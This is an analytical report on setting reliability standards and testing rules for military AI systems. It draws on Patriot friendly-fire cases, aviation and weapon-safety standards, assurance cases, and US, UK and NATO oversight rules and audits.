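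The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more awareness and control of engagements, and training them on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Change was slow, and in a 2006 test of new Patriot software, Hawley's team again saw many of the human problems that had appeared in Iraq. Simulated friendly-fire incidents were still far too common.

### How operators can trust too much and too little

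The Patriot crews trusted a flawed system too much. But people also abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, sometimes when the algorithm is still more accurate than they are, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The drop in trust after the squad robot's errors resembles this, although the experiment did not test whether people would have done better without the robot. Similarly, the students whose gauge-task aid was prone to false alarms were slow to act even on its correct alerts.

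Overtrust and algorithm aversion can both occur because operators react to the errors they notice, which may be very different from the errors a system makes. If an aid is right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent and can always be recognised, about 90% of operators who each use it 100 times will never see it fail. They may conclude that it never does. The other 10% will see at least one failure and may conclude that the aid fails about once in 100 uses, ten times the true rate. Neither group has seen enough uses to estimate that rate. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, nearly everyone would see several errors and have a better idea of what to expect. Higher reliability can therefore make it harder for operators to learn from experience how much to trust a system.

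In practice, operators also miss errors, especially when they are busy. Participants in the squad experiment only had to watch the robot and its team. In the 1993 flight simulation, people who only monitored the system caught its failures well, but those who also had to steer and manage fuel became complacent. A distracted operator may therefore keep trusting a system after missing a failure that would have lowered an attentive operator's trust.

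Training can raise or lower operators' trust in a system before they use it. The Patriot crews had few chances to learn from real misclassifications, which were rare and sometimes fatal, so they depended on what the Army told them. Test reports could have given them a more realistic picture than their own experience, because testers had seen failures that the crews had not.

### What a standard has to measure besides reliability

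A reliability threshold limits how often a system is wrong, but it does not determine whether operators know when the system is likely to be wrong, whether they notice its errors, or how they respond. A standard meant to support calibrated trust needs to measure these separately, with trained operators, before fielding. Measuring them after fielding would leave little room for correction because, as ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by then.

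Testers could begin by asking operators to estimate how the system performs in each part of its operating envelope, then compare the estimates with test results. For the drone aid, they might ask how many of 100 vehicles it would miss in clear air and how many in dust. This is more useful than asking how much operators trust the aid, because the estimates can be right or wrong. An operator who gives nearly the same figure for both conditions has not learned the aid's main weakness.

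Testers should also record how often operators accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. Trials need enough wrong outputs to make the second figure meaningful, so testers may have to insert some. But operators who meet an error every few minutes will stay alert, just as participants did when reliability kept changing. Some sessions should therefore contain a long stretch without errors, well beyond 20 minutes, followed by an unannounced failure. Operators should perform their usual duties throughout, since a test of monitoring alone would probably overstate how well they catch failures. Each of these sessions yields only one or two observations, so the trial would need many operators.

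The 2014 meta-analysis points to another measurement, which is how well operators do the task when the system stops working. Testers could switch off the drone aid without warning and count the vehicles that operators miss in the next few minutes. Comparing that count with the count for operators who have never used the aid would show whether relying on it has weakened operators' skills or their grasp of the situation.

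The standard should also require developers and testers to report every known type of failure to the people who write the training, and then check that operators can recognise each one. The Army could have tested Patriot crews this way by showing them tracks of friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as missiles and measuring how many they refused to engage in the time available. If crews could not tell the difference in time, more training would not have been enough, and the Army would have had to change the software, the rules of engagement or the information on the screen.

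These results must be able to stop a system from entering service. When the Army tested Patriot's new software in 2006, it classed soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than part of the system's performance. An official assessment concluded that the software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. According to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly left out the human problems and reported that all was well.

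## How do safety engineers decide what is reliable enough?

Engineers had to set minimum reliability levels for aircraft, industrial plants and weapons long before AI. Some of their standards limit how often a system may cause harm. Others compare the system with the person or machine it replaces, or require its developers to argue, with evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use.

### Limits that depend on the severity of the harm

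The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires any catastrophic failure of a large aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable", and forbids designs in which a single failure could cause one, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. Under the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *AC 25.1309-1B*, engineers calculate each failure's average probability per flight hour. The limit for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion.

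The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the reasoning behind this figure. Aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, roughly a tenth of all accidents, and regulators aimed for fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and shared the target equally among them:

(1 in 10 million) / 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour.

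The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions could barely meet the limit for each one and still miss the overall target by a factor of ten.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, derives reliability targets from the level of harm considered tolerable. Suppose the pressure in a boiler rises dangerously once a year, and the owner will accept one explosion in 5,000 years. The automatic shut-off may then fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it is needed. The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers functions that may fail between one in 100 and one in ten times they are needed, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so the shut-off needs level 3. For functions that run continuously, level 4 allows between one dangerous failure in a billion hours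 and one in 100 million hours.

Weapon designers set failure limits per fuze rather than per hour. A fuze arms a warhead and sets it off, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* allows its safety system to fail in one fuze in a million before a deliberate launch begins. The limit on accidental arming is one in 10,000 from then until the munition leaves its launch tube, and one in 1,000 from there until it reaches a safe distance. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a presentation by a US Army fuze engineer, lists the same limits, so a 2017 revision of the standard seems not to have changed them.

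Such small figures were meant to give "a reasonably good chance that no deaths would occur" in firing the whole stockpile, according to minutes of a 1965 Army meeting quoted in slides from NDIA, a US defence-industry association. With a million fuzes, a failure rate of one in a million gives only a 37% chance of no failures, while one in five million gives 82%. The engineers expected to do better than one in five million by using two independent safety features, each of which could fail as often as once in 2,500 uses.

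These limits apply to harmful outcomes of the whole system, not to every output of one component. An AI classifier can therefore be far less reliable than the limit if something else, independent of it, also has to fail before anyone dies. Without such a safeguard, the requirement would be extreme. An air-defence aid that classifies one object a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour. If every error could kill, it would have to err less than once in 3.6 trillion decisions to stay within the aviation limit, and no practical test could demonstrate that.

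Safety limits also cover only one kind of error, unintended functioning. A fuze that never arms would meet every limit in MIL-STD-1316 but would be useless. Redington therefore analyses unintended and intended functioning separately. An air-defence aid also needs figures for both, because its developers could meet any limit on attacks against friendly aircraft by writing software that never labels anything hostile.

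### Who may accept the risk that remains

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's general safety standard, sets no single limit. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe its outcome would be and how likely it is over the life of an item. Any death counts as a catastrophic outcome. A matrix, which NDIA reproduces, converts the two ratings into a level of risk.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
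|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a programme manager may accept low and medium risks, but serious ones need acceptance at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees several programmes. Only the acquisition executive of a military service, or of the whole department, may accept a high risk. A representative of the users must formally agree to serious and high risks. These steps must come before the hazard can harm anyone.

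Suppose engineers expect an air-defence battery to shoot down a friendly aircraft at some point during the battery's life. They rate the outcome "catastrophic" and its probability "occasional", which makes the risk "high", so an acquisition executive must sign off on it. If they lower the probability to "remote", the risk becomes "serious" and a less senior official can sign off. The "remote" category is wide, ranging from one in a million to one in 1,000 in the standard's example figures. The lead engineer for the assessment works for the programme manager, who usually wants the system fielded on time.

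The matrix was written for hazards whose probability engineers can estimate, and MIL-STD-882E has no specific guidance on AI, as NDIA slides noted in 2023, when a revision was under way. By 2024 a working group had identified 62 gaps of all kinds in the standard, and NDIA slides described a plan to fix them in two revisions, one after the other. In May 2026 the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to its safety rules, still cited MIL-STD-882E.

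### Why software has no simple failure rate

Hardware parts wear out or break at random, so engineers can run a thousand of them and count the failures. But copies of a program are identical, and every copy fails whenever it meets the conditions that trigger a fault.

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In *Patriot Missile Defense*, the US General Accounting Office (1992) traced the failure to a small timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. After about 20 hours the radar would look for its target in the wrong place, and the Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The failure rate therefore depended on how crews used the system as well as on the code. An army that restarted its batteries every eight hours might never have seen the failure, while one that ran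 them for days would have had the fault in every battery.

For this reason, engineers usually replace the failure rate with a level of rigour, which is the set of design, analysis and test tasks required for software given the harm it could cause. The civil aviation standard DO-178C has levels from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. MIL-STD-882E is similar, but the level also depends on how much control the software has. Rigour gives engineers reason to expect few faults, but it does not measure how often the software will fail, and engineers cannot treat a level as a failure rate under DO-178C.

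Army fuze reviewers are more pessimistic. According to Redington, their guidance puts the probability of software failure near 100%. Engineers enter this figure in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. If an accident requires two independent safeguards to fail, engineers multiply their probabilities of failure. If the software is certain to fail but a mechanical safeguard fails once in a million uses, the combined probability is one in a million, so engineers don't have to analyse the software.

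Safeguards outside the model may be the most useful idea in these standards for AI weapons, because they work even if nobody understands the model well. A switch that physically disconnects a launcher, or a fuel limit that keeps a weapon from reaching a town, limits the harm from any misclassification. But a safeguard has to be independent of the software it checks. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed that an operator who sees the label "missile" on a screen is a weak check on the software that produced the label.

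Machine learning creates a further problem because it breaks the link between requirements and code on which rigour depends. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe this problem from inside the aircraft industry in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. In conventional software, a requirement such as "warn the crew below 500 feet" leads to a design and then to specific lines of code. Reviewers can check that every requirement has code and that all the code serves a requirement. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples and stores it in numerical weights, often millions of them. No single weight represents "truck under trees", so reviewers cannot identify the part that meets a requirement or find a part that does something nobody wanted.

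A standard check on testing also fails for neural networks. Engineers normally measure how much of the code their tests have run, since an untested line may hide a fault. But every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage, which makes the measure useless.

A trained model is in one way easier to assess than ordinary software, because it usually makes enough mistakes for testers to estimate an error rate. That estimate holds only for conditions like those in the test.

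### Comparison with the person or system replaced

An error rate of a few per cent is far outside aviation's limits, but people often do no better. It may therefore seem more realistic to compare an AI system with the person it replaces than to set a fixed limit. The British rule does this by requiring a replacement to be at least as reliable. French railway engineers have a similar principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects its proposed AI rules to "maintain the current level of safety". Even the one-in-a-billion limit began as a comparison, since regulators started from the existing accident rate and aimed to cut it by at least three-quarters.

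Armed forces seldom know how reliable their people are. In combat, nobody may ever find out whether a vehicle that an operator ignored was hostile. In exercises the right answers are known, but the operators are often rested and expecting targets. Results also depend on who is tested. Certified baggage screeners are much better than novices, so an aid could outperform the novices but not the certified screeners. A fair baseline would come from ordinary operators on realistic shifts. It should include the spread of their results, because an aid that beats the average operator may still be worse than the best ones, whom a commander might otherwise assign to the hardest missions.

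Even with a baseline, testers have to weigh misses against false alarms. Suppose operators working alone miss 20 vehicles and mistake 30 boulders for vehicles, while the drone aid alone misses 10 vehicles and makes 60 false reports. The aid avoids 10 misses but adds 30 false reports, so it is better only if one miss matters more than three false reports. A commander about to send a convoy down the road might accept that trade, but few would if each report led to an airstrike. The two kinds of error can also harm different people. A missed gun truck endangers the force's own soldiers, while a false report may endanger civilians, so the total number of errors could fall while risk shifts from one group to the other.

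An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors happen together. Suppose 100 operators at separate posts each misidentify one aircraft in 100. If their errors are independent, about one operator will be wrong about any given aircraft, and the others can object. If every post uses the same classifier with the same data, the error rate can still be one in 100, but all the posts may be right about 99 aircraft and wrong about the next, leaving nobody to notice the mistake.

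A system that outperforms its predecessor may still not be reliable enough. A successor to Patriot that engaged one friendly aircraft for every ten enemy missiles would improve on Patriot's record in the 2003 campaign, but pilots would still be right to refuse to fly near it. Other systems have no predecessor or human baseline to compare against. For example, a program that reads every message an intelligence agency intercepts does a job that no team of analysts could do.

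### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. British defence suppliers have long written such cases for safety under Defence Standard 00-56. The format suits AI because it can combine test results, facts about the training data and operator trials.

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS, 2021) adapts the method to machine learning in six stages. Developers first define what the model does within the larger system and which hazards it could contribute to. They turn the system's safety requirements into specific requirements for the model, such as a maximum miss rate in rain. They then justify the training data, the choice and training of the model, its verification on separate data, and its deployment in the real system. At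 each stage they record their argument and the evidence for it. At the data stage, for example, they have to show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. This links the requirements to data and tests, which partly makes up for the lost link between requirements and code.

The table below shows what part of a case for the drone aid might look like, with invented figures. The overall claim is that the aid is acceptable for finding vehicles in daylight over desert or farmland, provided an operator checks each box.

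| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid misses at most 10% of vehicles | Unseen video of the same terrain predicts performance in service | It missed 30 of 500 vehicles | All the video came from one season |
| Operators reject most false boxes | Operators in a realistic trial behave as they would in service | Twelve operators rejected 85% of false boxes on six-hour shifts | They knew that testers were watching |
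| The aid warns the operator in poor visibility | The contrast check does not depend on the model | The warning appeared within two seconds in all 200 trials | No trial included smoke |

The second column is easy to neglect. A 6% miss rate in a test supports the claim only if the test video resembles the video the drone will capture in service, and a reviewer can challenge that assumption once someone has written it down. The case does not determine the 10% threshold, so someone has to choose it, either by setting a limit or by measuring what operators achieve without the aid.

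Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who must argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, which invites confirmation bias. She suggests that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

A British accident gives her objection some support. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case should have exposed the fire risk. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that many people assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and that this assumption had undermined the safety case. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified.

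Confirmation bias can affect any method, since a test team may also choose easy conditions. A written argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), propose that the writers of a case search for doubts that could defeat each claim, like those in the table's last column, and either resolve them or record them as unresolved. For a military system, the search is more likely to be honest if the reviewers gain nothing from fielding the system and can stop it from being fielded when a serious doubt remains.

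### Where civil certification of machine learning stands

Civil aviation regulators are developing a similar approach, which EASA calls learning assurance. Developers must provide adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new and disturbed inputs. In conventional development, engineers turn system requirements into code in stages, then test the result against each stage. Learning assurance adds a similar sequence for the model's data, training and verification. Developers must also check that the model behaves the same on an aircraft's small computer as on the powerful machines used to train it.

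EASA began with general guidance, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an application from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the FAA and Collins treated the network as level D. Collins documented its design, operating envelope, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed with Collins on how this evidence could satisfy existing FAA rules.

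The FAA is concerned that the joint standard now in preparation emphasizes how developers build a model and includes too little on evaluating the finished product. The agency wants evidence about the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. Armed forces that buy commercial models may find the FAA's approach more practical, because they can test a model even when its developer will not disclose the training data.

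SAE International, a US-based engineering body, calls the joint standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE, its European partner, calls it ED-324. Their committee started in 2019 and first analysed why existing standards were inadequate, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents are due in mid-2027, including one on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

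EASA's rules are also unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, covering AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on advanced automation, where the human user may not be present. EASA does not expect supervision alone to make such systems safe, writing in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" (EASA, 2026).

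None of these civil rules binds military aircraft. Military authorities often borrow from them, but the rules offer little guidance for the most dangerous military uses of AI. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first release of the joint standard will cover only levels C and D, because its drafters have not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA likewise planned at first to accept no machine learning in components at those levels. An aid that recommends a transport aircraft's altitude could fit within these limits, but a classifier whose error could lead a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft would belong at level A or B.

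## What do armed forces require before they field an AI system?

The main American, British and NATO rules on military AI set no general minimum for reliability. They prescribe who must approve a system, what developers and testers must do first, or which principles it should meet. They leave reliability figures to each programme, so two programmes could follow the same rules and field systems with very different miss rates.

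### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on AI in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once activated, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive binds every part of the department, including the military services.

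The directive requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" in a weapon. The weapon must work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and must be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". If it cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further input from the operator. The directive doesn't set a numerical threshold for "sufficient", so two test teams could both claim to comply even if one accepted 90% confidence that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 100 attacks and the other required 99% confidence of less than once in 10,000.

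The directive does provide for figures to be set later. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee research priorities that include "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but the paragraph gives no deadline or method. The same official must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of these weapons that do not use AI. For the AI, the matching paragraph calls for testable requirements only to put the department's ethical principles into practice, and the principle called "reliable" is the broad one that Probasco criticised.

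The directive is much more exact about who decides. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved.

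Semi-autonomous weapons and some non-lethal ones are exempt from this senior review, as are weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, provided that operators supervise them and that they target objects rather than people. Programmes must still test all of these weapons. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to qualify for the exemption, since its crew supervises it while it defends a site against missiles. But the exemption depends on a weapon's intended targets, so a weapon meant to attack missiles can avoid senior review even if its most dangerous error is to mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, as Patriot did in 2003.

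The directive does not cover unarmed systems. An AI aid on a reconnaissance drone would need no approval under it, even if commanders used the aid's reports to plan airstrikes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), objects to a related gap. Officials still tend to picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, but software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and chooses when to strike may soon make the lethal decision. CSIS wants the definition to include any software agent that can select and engage targets by itself.

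CSIS also proposes covering any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is far broader and might include the drone aid. Three senior officials could not review every update to every such program, so the change would work only if less senior reviewers handled the less dangerous software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update.

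The provisions described here date from January 2023 and may soon change, if they have not already. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. According to Tan, the update was still pending on 24 July.

### The US manual on operational testing

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), contains the most detailed binding procedures. Operational testing examines whether typical users can do their job with a system in realistic conditions, and live fire testing examines how well the system survives attack and how much damage it does. Unlike the directive, the manual also applies to unarmed systems, so it would cover the drone aid.

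Much of the manual is about ensuring that test data gives a fair measure of a model's performance. Developers train a model on one dataset, tune it on a second, and share a third with the testers so that both can check the finished model in the same way. The testers also hold a fourth dataset that the developers never see. It must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data, to show how the model performs when conditions change. For the drone aid, these examples might be video from a region and season for which the developers had no footage. Without this fourth dataset, a developer could tune the aid to the test and learn little about how it would perform elsewhere.

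Each programme's test strategy must report accuracy, precision (the share of alerts that are right) and recall (the share of real targets that the model finds), so a supplier could not pass with "95% accurate" alone. But the manual sets no minimum for any of the three, and refers instead to the performance metrics in the programme's own requirements. If a programme asked for a recall of 60% and the aid achieved 61%, the aid would meet its requirement while missing 39% of vehicles. Operational testers could still report that it was ineffective in the field, which is a real safeguard, but they would have no common pass mark to judge it against.

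The manual covers operators better than it covers thresholds. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does across its operating envelope, "including when the system exits the expected performance envelope", and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. These come close to direct measures of calibrated trust. Another item on the list, "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", is less useful, because a test that only checked for confidence would have passed the Patriot crews of 2003, who had plenty of confidence in their system.

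Testing continues after fielding. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests, and testers must support ways to detect drifting data, disengage the system, or go back to an earlier version of the model.

The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until methods for testing them mature, so it does not cover the commercial language models the department is giving to its staff, although general test rules may still apply to them. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, must approve any departure from the manual's procedures, but only for systems on the office's oversight list.

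### Principles, toolkits and guidebooks

The Pentagon's broader approach to trustworthy AI, which it calls Responsible AI, rests mostly on less binding documents. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traces how the approach developed. The department adopted five ethical principles in 2020, added six "tenets" on topics such as governance and testing in a May 2021 memorandum, and listed 64 lines of work in 2022.

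Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the department had signalled that its staff should implement the tenets, but that they were "not a department instruction" (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The ethical principles have more force for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them. Even for weapons, the principle on reliability sets no level of reliability that the AI must reach.

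The department's Responsible AI toolkit helps programmes apply the principles, and Manual 5000.101 refers testers to it for details. In February and September 2025 the Pentagon also issued guidebooks on developmental testing, which engineers do while they can still change the design. Guidebooks recommend methods but are not binding, so a team in a hurry can ignore them, though a capable team may get more from a good guidebook than from a vague directive.

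The January 2026 strategy changed the US defense department's approach to Responsible AI. According to GAO, the department should now use models free from developers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, and a model's "objectivity" is now a primary procurement criterion. Neither change concerns how often a model is wrong in a given task.

### Britain, NATO and the European Defence Agency

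Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024 to put its 2022 AI policy into practice. The first part is mandatory within the ministry and the armed forces. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations and requires more senior approval for riskier projects. Like the American rules, it sets no common minimum reliability level. Each project team must work out how reliable its system needs to be and justify the answer.

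NATO members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The reliability principle closely follows the American one. Under it, AI should have well-defined uses and be tested for safety, security and robustness within them. The principles are a political commitment that each member applies through its own procedures. The European Defence Agency's 2025 work on trustworthiness proposes specific technical measures, such as mean time to recovery, but it is advice to national ministries.

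Shared principles give allies little practical help when their forces operate side by side. In 2003, a British Tornado crew depended on the reliability of an American Patriot battery. The US Army's operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified descending aircraft, but the Royal Air Force could not have learned how often this happened from a statement that both countries value reliability. An agreement to exchange test results would have been more useful to the crew.

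| Rule | What it sets | Who decides | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | An approval process; general aims for testing; no figure | Three senior officials, twice, unless the weapon is exempt | Binds the US department |
| Manual 5000.101 | Test procedures; no pass mark | Each programme chooses its metrics; DOT&E approves departures for listed systems | Binds the US department, but not for generative AI or reinforcement learning |
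| Responsible AI tenets and toolkit | Principles and methods | Each part of the US department | Expectation or advice |
| 2025 developmental test guidebooks | Methods | Each programme | Advice |
| JSP 936 | An approval process; no pass mark | Named senior officers | Binds the UK ministry and forces |
| NATO principles | Principles | Each member state | Political commitment |
| European Defence Agency's 2025 work | Suggested measures | Each national ministry | Advice |

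The binding documents here are departmental policy. The US department can rewrite its own policy, or waive it through its Barrier Removal Board.

### What ten American projects did

Few outsiders can check how programmes apply these rules. GAO came closest when it surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects' uses included recognising targets, processing surveillance data and supporting tactical decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and NPR report the main results.

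| Question | Answers from the ten officials |
|---|---|
| Do the project's requirements align with the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes; three did not know |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes; four said no |
| Has the office set up an oversight body, or begun to? | Nine had |

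The most worrying result for operators is that three officials did not know about monitoring. A model's performance can fall when its surroundings change, and if nobody monitors it, the operator may be the first to find out. The answers on risk are harder to interpret, because an office that has identified risks may have looked more carefully than one that has not. The four that had found none could therefore be in the worse position.

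All ten projects had taken at least one step towards the tenet on governance. Some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know how monitoring will work. Officials described their own projects, and the survey did not measure any system's performance. GAO cautions that ten cases cannot show how common these problems are. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. Even if GAO had picked its ten cases at random, a result of three in ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%.

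GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy, so it could not measure the strategy's effects. The answers describe how projects treated the tenets when the department was under less pressure to move fast.

The offices that should help programmes follow the guidance were already struggling. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. A council meant to resolve problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work from 2022 were unfinished. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR.

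### Fewer independent testers

The US test office, DOT&E, has also shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days, which he projected would save $300 million a year. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), citing a GAO audit, reports that the number of posts had risen to 45 by September 2025.

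DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years at 237 or more. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, and others left because DOT&E decided it no longer needed to oversee them. Even with the shorter list, each civilian post now covers nearly four programmes, up from about two before the cuts. The actual increase in workload is larger because the office also lost contractors.

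Two of the cuts directly affect AI. The reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, along with one that covered space and missile defence, though it also created new units for cyber and space. The office oversees only 15 of about 110 active programmes on the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast-track route for prototypes and rapid fielding. Staff told GAO that the military services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. Manual 5000.101 still applies to an AI system on the fast track, but if the system is not on the oversight list, the independent office does not have to approve departures from it.

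In its summary of *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO acknowledges that recent DoD changes streamlined some processes, but concludes that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO found that the staff cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault as a result. That is weak reassurance so soon after the cuts, especially as faults take longer to come to light when there are fewer testers. *Weapon Systems Testing* lists questions for Congress, including whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track programmes.

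### Is delay the greater risk?

Supporters of faster fielding argue that a slow process also leads to deaths. Troops who wait two years for a useful aid must fight without it, and nobody counts the resulting losses as a failure of testing. In November 2025, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would accept more "acquisition risk" to reduce "operational risk", according to Military Times. Acquisition risk is the chance that a programme wastes money or delivers something flawed, and operational risk is the chance that troops lack what they need in combat. At SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth complained of "committee cycles measured in months and years", and the strategy issued that month also ranked delay as the greater risk.

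CSIS also argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is fielding autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, so the United States falls further behind while it deliberates. The Russian lead may be smaller than this suggests, since CSIS judges in the same analysis that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish. CSIS also wants the United States to experiment with these systems in training and exercises, and to evaluate systematically where they fail. Its argument therefore supports starting tests earlier, but gives little support to skipping them.

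Advocates of testing reply that good testing can make fielding faster. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policy with the practices of leading companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly as the design develops, use detailed digital models, and keep collecting user feedback. Pentagon policies for the acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. Programmes blame some of their delays on problems found in testing, but the faults would exist without the tests, and those found late would usually have been cheaper to fix early.

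Companies that sell to civilians do not face an enemy who studies their products for weaknesses, so their methods may not be enough for weapons. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part. The Navy rejected one, which would have required testers to plan for continuing feedback from users. As of March 2026, officials planned to revise the department-wide test policies by the end of the year, but some of the services' own revisions would take until the end of 2027. The *2025 Annual Report* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, calls for "significant and sustained investments" in test facilities, including those for AI.

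Moving risk from acquisition to operations can also defeat Hegseth's purpose, because troops will run into the faults that testers miss. The value of early fielding depends largely on how quickly anyone would notice that a system was doing harm.

Suppose operators in one sector need to find 100 vehicles a month and miss 20 of them without help. The drone aid has a 70% chance of cutting the misses to 10 and a 30% chance of distracting operators, which would raise the misses to 30. The aid will be in use for up to two years, and a three-month test would show for certain whether it helps. The table gives the expected number of extra vehicles that operators would find over the two years.

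| Choice | Calculation | Extra vehicles found |
|---|---|---|
| Test for three months, then field the aid only if it works | 0.7 × 10 × 21 | 147 |
| Field at once; nobody notices if the aid does harm | (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) × 24 | 96 |
| Field at once; withdraw a harmful aid after three months | 0.7 × 10 × 24 − 0.3 × 10 × 3 | 159 |

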